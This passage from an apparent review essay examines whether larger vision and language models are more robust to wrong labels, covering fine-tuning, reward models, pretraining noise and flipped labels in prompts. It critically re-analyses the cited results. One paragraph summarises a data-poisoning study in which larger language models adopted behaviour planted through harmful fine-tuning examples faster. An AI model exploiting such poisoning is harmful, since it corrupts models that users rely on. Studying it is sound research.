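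The actual noise was milder than the nominal rates. The experiments used active learning, in which a model trains on a small labeled set, selects 2,048 more pictures for labeling, and repeats. Every run began with 1,024 correctly labeled pictures. If these stayed in the training set, only about 53% of the labels were wrong after the first round at a nominal 80%. The 90% results on CIFAR-10 suggest that the clean pictures stayed, or at least that their influence lasted. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so labels that are wrong 90% of the time carry no information, but the models reached 66% to 73% accuracy. The rankings at that rate therefore mostly reflect how well each model used about a thousand clean pictures.

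The published accuracies are also averaged over all labeling budgets, from runs in which clean pictures made up a third of the data to runs in which they were a very small share. Each round stopped early and lasted at most 20 epochs, so the models had little time to memorize wrong labels. The tables don't report the spread across repeated runs, so some of the small differences in accuracy drops may be due to chance.

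### Training to the last epoch

The larger model did worse in a comparison that trained both models for 50 epochs. *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise* (Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) compared ViT-Small with ViT-Base, which has the same 12 layers but is twice as wide and has roughly four times the parameters. It trained them with symmetric label noise on two datasets, one of about 27,000 chest X-rays in three classes and one of 100,000 tissue images in nine. It reported results for both the best epoch and the average of the last five.

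When trained from scratch on the tissue images, ViT-Base ended with lower accuracy than at its best epoch, and Khanal and colleagues suspect that its size made it overfit the wrong labels. They then pretrained both ViT sizes on the same medical images without labels, hiding 60% or 75% of each image and training the network to reconstruct the hidden part. Accuracy rose, especially on the tissue images when label noise was high, but ViT-Base still overfit by the last epochs.

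Wrong labels can't damage this kind of pretraining, because it doesn't use labels. But pretraining only sets the initial weights, and 50 epochs of training on noisy labels can undo part of the benefit. Xue and colleagues had reported a similar result for contrastive pretraining, which raised accuracy before the network overfit.

These results are compatible with those of Mots'oehli and colleagues, whose early stopping would have hidden any later drop in accuracy. A larger model can reach a higher peak accuracy and also lose more of it afterward. Khanal and colleagues also tried Co-teaching, which trains only on low-loss examples because mislabeled ones tend to have high losses. It worked poorly with ViTs trained from scratch, but both sizes improved significantly after pretraining.

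The study is weak evidence about the effect of model size. The results for the two ViTs appear only as plotted curves, and the significance tests on architecture compare ViT-Small with ResNet18, a small convolutional network, rather than with ViT-Base. Khanal and colleagues picked the best epoch by test accuracy, which inflates the peak accuracy and so exaggerates the later fall. On the tissue images, one of the two pretraining methods ran for up to 800 epochs with ViT-Small but only 400 with ViT-Base.

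### Parameters or features?

Larger pretrained models usually have better features, so comparing models by size partly compares their features. An older experiment by Jiang and colleagues helps separate the two. They fine-tuned seven networks pretrained on ImageNet, with 2.2 to 54.2 million parameters, on two datasets at ten noise rates from 0% to 80%. The datasets were Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 of ImageNet's classes, and Stanford Cars, which has 196 models of car.

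Jiang and colleagues found that networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more accurate after fine-tuning on noisy labels. With labeling errors from the web, the correlation was 0.91 on Mini-ImageNet and 0.88 on Stanford Cars. They found no such correlation when they trained the same architectures from scratch, so the advantage came from the pretrained features.

ImageNet accuracy is only a rough stand-in for size, since its correlation with parameter count across the seven networks is about 0.7. EfficientNet-B5 was the most accurate (83.3%) with 28.3 million parameters, while Inception-ResNet-v2 reached 80.3% with almost twice as many.

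The correlation is limited evidence about robustness for two reasons. Jiang and colleagues averaged each network's peak accuracy over all ten noise rates, including zero, so a network that is better on clean labels can score higher even if noise reduces its accuracy more. Mini-ImageNet also consists of ImageNet classes, which the pretrained networks had already learned from mostly correct labels.

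The second problem appears in their results for Inception-ResNet-v2 with symmetric noise. On Mini-ImageNet, whose classes the pretraining data had covered, pretraining raised average peak accuracy from 58.3% to 82.3% and made noise almost harmless, as the 95% interval across noise rates shrank from ±10.3 points to ±1.9. On Stanford Cars, whose classes it had not covered, average accuracy rose from 53.8% to 70.0%, but the interval only shrank from ±24.4 points to ±16.8.

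*An Embedding is Worth a Thousand Noisy Labels* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2024) compared the features of Base and Large ViTs from three families by classifying each test picture with a vote among the 11 to 51 training pictures with the most similar features. MAE models are pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of pictures, CLIP models to match pictures to captions, and DINOv2 models on 142 million pictures without labels. On CIFAR-100, going from Base to Large raised accuracy from 45.2% to 56.2% for MAE, from 69.0% to 75.7% for CLIP and from 89.4% to 91.7% for DINOv2.

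The type of pretraining mattered more than size. DINOv2 Base beat CLIP Large by almost 14 points, and MAE Large scored below ResNet-50 (60.3%), which has about a twelfth as many parameters.

Di Salvo and colleagues added no label noise in this comparison, but a simple example shows why better features should help against it. Suppose each of an image's neighbors has a 60% chance of coming from the image's own class and a 40% chance of coming from one other class. With correct labels, a vote among 51 neighbors is wrong about 7% of the time. With 40% symmetric noise on ten classes, it is wrong about 16% of the time. If the chances are 90% and 10%, the vote is almost never wrong in either case. Wrong labels mostly cause errors on images whose neighbors are closely split between classes, and better features leave fewer such images.

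In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on frozen features from DINOv2 and from two versions of ResNet-50, one pretrained on ImageNet and one with contrastive learning. As the share of wrong labels rose, accuracy stayed nearly flat, at a level set by the quality of the features, while a ResNet-50 trained end to end overfit. On CIFAR-10, the classifier with DINOv2 features reached 95.7% accuracy when trained on human labels that were 40% wrong, compared with about 98.7% on cleaner human labels.

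Zhu and colleagues' flat curves seem to contradict Wang and Zhang, whose linear classifier on frozen features lost about 40 points of accuracy at 40% noise. But they used only 5,000 pictures, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. Zhu and colleagues also tuned their classifier by cross-validation, and Wang and Zhang recovered most of the lost accuracy once they tuned the penalty on large weights. Neither team compared models of different sizes from one family, so the flat curves support freezing the network but only indirectly support using a larger one.

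### Everyday photographs and X-rays

The results that favor larger models come mostly from CIFAR and Mini-ImageNet, whose everyday photographs resemble the pretraining data. Medical images do not resemble that data, and Gu and colleagues had already found that ImageNet pretraining didn't help on lymph-node images.

Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification*, kept the model size fixed and varied the pretraining. They fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on 15,000 chest X-rays with 11 possible findings and up to 40% symmetric label noise. They compared a version pretrained on ImageNet's labels with DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which had a larger pretraining set. The table shows AUC in percent, averaged over the findings.

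| Pretraining | No noise | 40% noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.4 | 80.7 | 5.6 |
| DINOv2 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 8.7 |
| DINOv3 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 12.4 |

The model that performed best with correct labels performed worst at 40% noise. It was therefore the least robust by both its performance under noise and its drop from the correct-label result. By contrast, the larger models on CIFAR had bigger drops but kept their lead in accuracy. Each finding is a yes-or-no label, so 40% noise is close to the 50% limit, where labels carry no information.

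The reversal is less certain than it looks in the table. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues report that DINOv3 scored 84.6 at 20% noise, 7.3 points above the ImageNet version. The ImageNet version must therefore have scored about 77.3 at 20% noise but 80.7 at 40%. The extra wrong labels probably didn't help, so two training runs can apparently differ by three points or more by chance. The published intervals don't include this variation because they come from resampling the test images. A single finding, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), also accounts for over two fifths of the difference between the two models' drops. DINOv3 lost 33.9 points on it, and the ImageNet version lost 1.2.

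Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tested a DINOv3 model with 7 billion parameters, keeping it frozen and training only a small classifier on top. With the datasets' original labels, it scored roughly 3 to 7 points lower than the best fine-tuned models, which had 86 to 89 million parameters. They didn't test it with added label noise. Freezing protects the model's features from wrong labels but also prevents them from adapting to X-rays, and the model's size didn't make up for that.

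On everyday photographs, the disagreement is mostly about which measure to use, since larger models are nearly always more accurate but their accuracy sometimes drops less than that of smaller models and sometimes more. On medical images, the domain is one of several possible causes of larger models' overfitting. Khanal and colleagues pretrained on images from the target domain and still saw the larger model overfit, but their pretraining sets had at most 100,000 images and they trained for a long time. Separating these causes would require an experiment that fine-tunes models of several sizes after both general and in-domain pretraining, with the same stopping rule.

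### Wrong labels in the pretraining data

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, pretrained ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) and ViT-B/16 (86 million) on ImageNet with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. At 30% noise, ImageNet accuracy fell from 80.0% to 73.1% for ResNet-50 and from 78.7% to 68.1% for ViT-B/16. They conclude that ViT-B/16 is less robust to this noise. Nearly all of the difference appears at the highest noise rate. At 20%, accuracy fell by 3.7 points for ResNet-50 and 4.0 for ViT-B/16.

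The two networks differ in more than size. ResNet-50 is convolutional and was trained for 600 epochs with label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's weight to the other classes and so reduces the effect of a wrong label. ViT-B/16 is a transformer and was trained for 300 epochs without label smoothing.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues pretrained the networks to match pictures with captions and swapped up to 30% of the captions. The ranking again depended on the measure. ViT-B/16 lost slightly more percentage points of accuracy than the other network (6.9 against 6.1) but a smaller share of its accuracy (15% against 19%). It had also trained on more picture-caption pairs, about 27 million against 15 million.

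Chen and colleagues then adapted the pretrained networks to other tasks by training new linear classifiers on their frozen features. Label noise of 5% or 10% in pretraining slightly improved accuracy on 14 ordinary classification tasks. But noise steadily reduced accuracy when the test pictures differed in style from the training ones, such as sketches after training on photographs. Their explanation is that fitting wrong labels spreads the features over more directions. A little spreading gives a new classifier more directions to use, but at higher noise rates the added directions mostly encode the wrong labels.

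Fine-tuning the whole network nearly eliminated these differences for ResNet-50, but a significant gap remained for ViT-B/16. This result would fit the finding that larger language models forget less of what they memorize, although the same differences in architecture and training could also explain it.

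## Fine-tuned language models of different sizes

Developers release language models in families of several sizes, so a simple way to test whether larger models cope better with wrong labels is to fine-tune a whole family on the same noisy examples. Very few studies have done this. Most compare a small model from one family with a large model from another, with mixed results.

### Three models on three tasks

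Li and Sen (2026), in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B (about 500 million) and Llama-2-7B (7 billion). The tasks were judging whether a Yelp review was positive or negative, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. Each task had 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, of which Li and Sen corrupted 20%, 30% or 40%. They flipped sentiment labels, replaced answers with random ones from the training set, and replaced translations with unrelated French sentences.

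The table shows results on 1,000 clean test examples per task. The score is accuracy for sentiment, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for question answering, and overlap with a reference translation (BLEU) for translation. All three scores range from 0 to 100.

| Task | Model | No noise | 20% | 30% | 40% | Drop at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 15.8 |
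| Sentiment | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 36.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 9.0 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 3.9 |
| Questions | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 18.3 |
| Questions | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 11.8 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Translation | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 2.1 |
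| Translation | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 1.6 |

Llama-2, the largest model, had the highest score on every task at every noise rate, so it was the most robust by that measure. However, the number of points lost to noise did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Li and Sen conclude that noise hurt the smaller models more on sentiment and translation, and the larger ones more on question answering. But on sentiment, Qwen2 lost more than twice as many points as GPT-2, which has a quarter as many parameters.

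GPT-2 also started so low on two of the tasks that its drops there are weak evidence about its robustness. On question answering it lost only 3.9 points, but its starting score was only 35.5. On translation it could barely do the task, and it lost 64% of its score, compared with 5% for Qwen2 and 3% for Llama-2.

### How much one run can tell

Llama-2 scored 52.2 on question answering when 30% of its training answers were wrong, but 73.9 when 40% were. Extra wrong answers are very unlikely to have added 22 points, so chance differences between runs must be large. Li and Sen checked this on the sentiment task by training Llama-2 with three more random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The three runs scored between 94.0% and 94.5% with correct labels, and 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% with 40% of the labels flipped.

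The four noisy runs, including the 85.1% in the table, average 72.9%, below GPT-2's 75.5%. Li and Sen report only one noisy run each for GPT-2 and Qwen2, so the order of the three models on this task could easily change with different seeds.

The run that scored 27.2% did worse than random guessing, which would score about 50% on a two-class task. The model may have learned to reverse many of the labels, or it may have written text that was neither label, which counts as wrong. Llama-2 scored 1.1% before any fine-tuning, presumably because it wrote text that was neither label.

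With two classes, flipping 40% of the labels leaves very little signal, so small differences between runs can decide whether the model finds the pattern. Li and Sen also suspect that Llama-2 was near a critical threshold. This can't fully explain the question-answering results, where the wrong answers came from a large pool and rarely matched. The training settings may have contributed there. Llama-2's learning rate was ten times that of the other two models and its batches were a quarter of the size, although Rolnick and colleagues had found that noisy labels call for lower learning rates and larger batches.

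A small spread between clean runs therefore doesn't show that noisy runs will also have a small spread. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model with 395 million parameters to choose among named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. Four runs on the full clean training set all scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. Symmetric noise lowered the score by 3.4 points at a rate of 20% and by 8.7 points at 40%, but they ran each noisy setting only once.

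### Differences other than size

Li and Sen's three models differ in pretraining and fine-tuning as well as size. Three different developers pretrained them on different text, several years apart. Li and Sen fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for Qwen2 and Llama-2. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank of these matrices determines their size, which limits how much they can memorize. Li and Sen cite earlier work that found LoRA more robust to label noise than full fine-tuning for this reason.

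On the sentiment task, the rank was 8 for Qwen2 and 32 for Llama-2. Given the models' dimensions, Qwen2 had about 4 million trainable weights and Llama-2 about 80 million, compared with 124 million for GPT-2. The nominally largest model therefore had fewer weights available for memorizing wrong labels than the smallest, but it still had better features. The experiment thus varied memorization capacity and feature quality separately, and in no particular order.

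The models also received different amounts of training. On the same task, Qwen2 trained for about 375 updates, GPT-2 for about 940 and Llama-2 for about 1,900, because their batch sizes differed. On translation, GPT-2 went through the data 30 times, Llama-2 10 times and Qwen2 3 times. The models therefore had unequal time to memorize, and Liu and Lu found that larger networks also fit noisy training sets in fewer steps.

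Li and Sen tested one of these differences by training GPT-2 with LoRA on the sentiment task. With 40% of labels flipped, it scored 73.9%, compared with 75.5% with full fine-tuning, and they conclude that the fine-tuning method does not confound their results. The test doesn't fully support that conclusion because it covers only the smallest model on one task. It doesn't show how Llama-2 would have performed with full fine-tuning, and for that model LoRA trains only about 1% as many weights as full fine-tuning.

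GPT-2 scored 75.5% when Li and Sen flipped the labels of examples chosen for their influence on the model. In the ablation, they flipped labels at random instead, and GPT-2 scored 82.3%. That is a drop of 9.0 points, the same as Llama-2's. It is unclear whether they chose the flips for Llama-2 and Qwen2 by influence or at random, so part of the gap between the models on this task may come from the choice of examples.

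### Sizes within one family

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fine-tuned several sizes of one model family, such as Pythia, Qwen, Llama or Gemma, on randomly wrong labels with the same method and repeated runs, though a few come close. Experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels have used randomly flipped labels as a control.

In *RobustFT*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two closely related Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They trained each model with LoRA for two passes through the data, with 30%, 50% or 70% of the training examples corrupted. The table averages the models' scores on five tests, covering general knowledge, science, medical research, reading comprehension and the sentiment of financial news.

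| Model | Before fine-tuning | 30% noise | 50% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2 | 63.6 | 55.8 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.5 | 72.3 | 56.6 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.1 | 76.0 | 59.5 | 45.7 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models are not inherently more robust. The 8B Llama still beat the 3B one in 11 of 15 comparisons, but its average lead shrank from 17 points before fine-tuning to 9 points at 30% noise and about 1 point at 50%. The larger ViT's lead on CIFAR-100 shrank similarly.

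Fine-tuning on data with 30% wrong answers still improved the 3B model on average, but left the two larger models about 4 points worse than before fine-tuning. The larger models already answered more questions correctly, so noisy training could improve them less and harm them more. There was no run on clean data, so it is unclear how much of the change was due to the noise.

Some of the convergence at 70% noise was probably unavoidable. The medical and financial tests each have three possible answers. If the wrong answers were spread evenly, each would appear in 35% of the training examples and the correct one in only 30%, and a larger model can't do much to overcome labels like that. All three models scored between 30% and 38% on these tests, about what guessing would give.

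Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, come closest to a systematic comparison of sizes within model families. They studied 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters, including two or three sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2. In part of the study, they replaced 25% to 100% of the answers in a set of about 11,000 instructions. The replacements were either answers to other questions or "counterfactual" answers, which Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to contradict the correct ones.

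Scaria and colleagues report a "capability curse", in which larger, more capable models learned these wrong answers more readily. This is weaker evidence that larger models are fragile than the name suggests. When 75% or 100% of the answers are wrong, the wrong answers are the main pattern in the data, and a better learner should pick them up sooner. Counterfactual answers also follow a rule, and a model needs some knowledge of a fact to contradict it convincingly. Before this training, the 270-million-parameter Gemma answered only 42% of the test questions correctly, compared with 94% for the 4-billion-parameter one. Scaria and colleagues compared their results with models that had no further fine-tuning, so they can't separate the effect of the wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

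Research on deliberately planted training data covers the widest range of model sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on data with a small share of harmful examples. Larger models generally adopted the unwanted behavior faster, though Gemma 2 probably showed the opposite trend. The researchers left out flipped labels because they were studying models that generate text. Their harmful examples all taught the same behavior, whereas random label errors teach nothing consistent.

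Results on real annotation errors cover only two models, from different families. *NoiseBench* (2024) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-Large and the much smaller DistilRoBERTa to find names in text, using labels from crowd workers, automatic rules and language models. Both models memorized real errors early in training and simulated errors later.

### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Reward models are language models whose scores developers use to train chatbots. They learn from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, so a wrong label marks the worse response as better. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the preferences in four datasets and measured what share of its best accuracy each reward model kept.

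| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The 7-billion-parameter base model kept the smallest share on three of the four datasets. But the chat version of the same size kept 14 points more on HH-RLHF, perhaps because its developer had already trained it on part of that dataset. The measure is also a relative loss, so it favors models whose initial accuracy is close to chance.

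*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found the opposite trend with a different measure, the average gap between a reward model's scores for the preferred and the rejected response. Swapping 16.3% of the preferences halved this gap for DeBERTa, a text-classification model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger Gemma-2-2B. The paper suggests that capacity affects robustness, although the two models also have very different architectures.

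A perfect learner's score gap would also shrink as more preferences are swapped. Suppose everyone agrees which of two responses is better. If 10% of these preferences are swapped, the ideal score gap is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. At 30% it is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, but the learner still ranks the better response higher every time. A model whose gap shrinks less could be more robust or just overconfident.

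Model families can differ greatly in robustness even when the task and the noise are the same. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen and Llama models for matching a reference answer, and replaced some of the references with the model's own most common wrong answer. Most models did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong references as with none. On mathematics, Qwen tolerated up to 70%, while Llama got worse at 50% and fitted the wrong references almost as fast as the right ones. If a small Llama is compared with a large Qwen, a difference between families could therefore look like an effect of size.

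### Random tokens in the pretraining text

Errors in pretraining text work differently because a language model learns to predict every next token, so the corrupted tokens are also training targets. The clearest result on model size is still the earlier finding that random tokens made training diverge more often in larger models.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, trained models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters on text in which some sequences were replaced entirely with random tokens. They tested whether a short warm-up on artificial sequences generated by small random networks would help. The warm-up lowered the final loss on clean text at both sizes. With 15% of the sequences corrupted, the 1-billion-parameter model with the warm-up needed 49% fewer tokens of ordinary text to match the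 one without it.

A sequence of random tokens is easy to recognize after the first few, so in principle a model can learn to treat it separately from real text. A flipped sentiment label has no comparable sign that it is wrong. Guo and colleagues suspect that models trained without the warm-up needlessly use earlier random tokens to predict later ones. In the warmed-up models, attention between corrupted tokens kept decreasing during noisy training.

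These results don't show whether larger models tolerate corrupted text better, because the two sizes were trained differently. The small model trained for 10,000 steps with up to half of its sequences corrupted, while the large one trained for 25,000 steps over a narrower range of corruption levels.

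## Wrong labels in the prompt instead of the training data

A language model can also learn from labeled examples without training, which researchers call in-context learning. A developer puts the examples in the prompt, followed by a new input, and the model continues the pattern. For example, a prompt might list a dozen film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and end with an unlabeled review. The model's weights don't change, so even a large model can't store wrong labels in them. But wrong labels can still conflict with what the model learned in pretraining, where "positive" usually went with praise. Prompt experiments show how a model's size affects whether it follows the labels or its pretraining.

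### Larger models follow flipped labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested models on six two-class tasks, such as sentiment and hate speech. Each prompt had 16 examples per class, and they varied the share of flipped labels from none to all. They scored answers against the unflipped labels, so a model that ignored the flips would keep its accuracy, while a model with 90% accuracy that fully adopted them would drop to 10% when every label was flipped.

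Wei and colleagues tested five model families: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), InstructGPT, Codex, PaLM (8, 62 and 540 billion) and Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM with extra training on instructions. Flipping labels in the prompt barely changed small models' answers. With every label flipped, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM's fell as low as 31%. The researchers conclude that the ability to override what a model learned in pretraining emerges with scale.

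The evidence that size causes models to follow flipped labels is uneven. OpenAI has not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models. When the labels were flipped, the accuracy of the GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, even at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues counted all of them as "small" for that reason, which makes the claim about small models partly circular. PaLM gives the cleanest comparison because its three sizes had the same training data and procedure. Flan-PaLM followed the flipped labels no better than guessing would, even at 540 billion parameters, so later training can cancel the effect of size.

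Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which are unrelated to the task. Small models lost much of their accuracy and large ones lost little. This suggests that the small models had mostly relied on the meaning of the label words and made little use of the pairing between inputs and labels, which would explain why flipping the labels had little effect on them.

Large models don't follow flipped labels completely either. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found that models with 40 to 70 billion parameters learned flipped labels well enough to beat guessing. But the models' accuracy leveled off well below what they reached with ordinary labels, even with as many examples as the prompt could hold.

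### Sensitivity levels off

In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Yoo and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of example labels that were correct, and called its slope the label-correctness sensitivity. The average sensitivity over 17 datasets was about 0.3, meaning that accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every additional 1% of the labels that were wrong. The highest sensitivity was 0.815, on a hate-speech dataset.

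Across five models with 1.5 to 175 billion parameters, sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with size up to about 6 billion parameters and then leveled off, while accuracy with correct labels kept rising. Beyond that size, models therefore lost accuracy at about the same rate, and the larger ones were more accurate at every noise rate.

The rise in sensitivity below 6 billion parameters may partly reflect how much accuracy the models had to lose, since they barely beat guessing on the tasks with a sensitivity under 0.1. The plateau may not extend to stronger models, because the largest model compared was GPT-3, which never reversed its answers in the experiments by Wei and colleagues. More examples in the prompt raised sensitivity, and a more detailed description of the task lowered it.

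### Open models from 2025 and 2026

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks. Every example label was wrong: the two labels were swapped on two-class tasks, and each label was moved to the next class on tasks with three or four classes. The table shows the accuracy of the three Gemma 3 models, averaged over the eight tasks.

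| Gemma 3 model | Eight correct examples | Eight wrong examples | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 66.9% | 51.5% | 15.4 |
| 4 billion | 79.5% | 67.4% | 12.1 |
| 12 billion | 84.4% | 59.6% | 24.8 |

The largest model lost the most accuracy and the middle one lost the least, so the loss did not rise or fall steadily with size in this range.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't flip labels at all, because their "semantic override rate" was zero. That rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do. The accuracy figures suggest partial flipping. After eight flipped examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 37.4% on sentiment in film reviews, so it gave the flipped answer more often than not. The instruction-tuned version scored 47.4%, which fits the pattern of PaLM and Flan-PaLM. *Understanding In-Context Learning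 Beyond Transformers* (2025) also found that models with only 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could learn flipped labels on tasks that test understanding of a given text.

The clearest result on size comes from *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which tested four base models from the Qwen3 family. Each prompt had twelve labeled sentences on a simple contrast, such as animals versus food. In half of the prompts, the two label words were swapped, so "food" followed the sentences about animals. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the model gave the label that fit the examples and the probability it gave the other label.

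| Qwen3 model | Margin, ordinary labels | Margin, swapped labels | Part due to the examples | Part due to word meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

The examples and the word meanings support the same answer when the labels are ordinary, so their effects add up, but they oppose each other when the labels are swapped. Both effects grew with model size, but the effect of the examples grew faster. The smallest model was evenly split on swapped labels, while the largest favored the swapped label by nearly three to one.

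Gao and Gao also looked for the cause inside the models. At all four sizes, they found attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that retrieve the labels of matching examples, and others that suppress the ordinary meaning of the label words. Both groups had a larger total effect in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one. So the larger models followed swapped labels because these heads had a stronger effect, without any new mechanism. The study covers four simple contrasts and no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

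### A new rule or a few mistakes?

Whether a model should follow flipped labels depends on the rest of the prompt. Suppose a prompt contains twelve film reviews and every label is flipped. The simple rule that "positive" means bad and "negative" means good explains all twelve, so a model that follows it has interpreted the prompt correctly. If only four labels are flipped, the ordinary meanings explain the other eight, so the four are probably mistakes and a model should disregard them.

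Suppose an ideal learner sees twelve labels and must decide whether they follow the ordinary rule or its reverse. If each label breaks the true rule with a probability of 10%, it makes the rule it fits nine times as likely relative to the other. With four labels flipped, the ordinary rule fits four more labels than the reversed one, so the labels favor it by $9^4 = 6{,}561$ to one. With eight flipped, they favor the reversed rule by the same ratio, which is enough to overturn a pretraining preference of a thousand to one for the ordinary meaning. The learner's accuracy against the ordinary labels would therefore stay flat until well over half of them were flipped, and then collapse.

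The table compares this learner with two others. All three are invented and correctly recognize the sentiment of 90% of reviews.

| Learner | No labels flipped | 4 of 12 flipped | All 12 flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the example labels | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Infers the most likely rule | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Copies the label of one similar example | 90% | 63% | 10% |

Prompts with every label flipped can't distinguish the learner that infers the rule from the one that copies. The sensitivity measure of Yoo and colleagues ranks them the wrong way round. The slope fitted at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% correct labels is 0.96 for the learner that infers the rule and 0.80 for the copier. The low accuracies that Wei and colleagues found with every label flipped therefore show that larger models make more use of the examples, not that they are easier to mislead with occasional mistakes.

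*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reports similarly ambiguous results for six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. When all eight examples carried the label "cat", the models correctly labeled descriptions of dogs at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B, the largest, got 42% right when one of the eight labels was "dog", but none when all eight were "cat". Its drop from balanced labels to all "cat" labels was the largest, mainly because it had the highest accuracy with balanced labels. A prompt with only one label also gives little indication that any other answer is allowed.

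### Why larger models might be worse at ignoring mistakes

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, give a theoretical reason why larger models might handle mistakes worse. They analyze a simplified transformer that predicts a number from the examples in its prompt. Its size is the number $r$ of feature directions it can use, and pretraining fills these with the directions in which inputs vary most. A small model keeps only the most important features, while a large one also covers minor ones. After long pretraining, the expected squared error is about

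$$U + \frac{r\,(S + \sigma^2) + (S - U)}{M},$$

where $S$ is the variance of the correct labels, $U$ is the part of it that depends on features the model doesn't cover, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label errors and $M$ is the number of examples in the prompt. As the model grows, $U$ shrinks, but each added direction also picks up noise.

The formula implies that an extra direction helps only if it accounts for more than $(S+\sigma^2)/(M-1)$ of the label variance. With 16 examples and no label errors, this threshold is about 7% of $S$. If the errors vary as much as the correct labels, it rises to about 13%. With 160 examples, the two thresholds fall to about 0.6% and 1.3%. A larger model is therefore at a disadvantage mainly when the prompt is short and its extra features say little about the task.

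Shi and colleagues say a gap in robustness requires two conditions. Pretraining must have taught the larger model noisy or harmful features, and the prompt must contain noise in its labels or inputs. Input noise includes chance variation in a small sample, so nearly every short prompt meets the second condition.

They also tested Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on five tasks, with 16 examples per prompt. Larger models were more accurate with correct labels but lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while the accuracy of small models barely changed. In a separate test with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt, Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the relevant text, while Llama 2 70B attended to both the relevant and the irrelevant text.

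The theory applies to prompts with a few wrong labels, but it doesn't explain the reversed predictions that occur when most labels are flipped. Its label errors are random and average out to zero, so they make predictions less accurate but don't reverse them. The model in the theory also attaches no prior meaning to label words, so the examples have none to override.

### Small transformers trained on noisy examples

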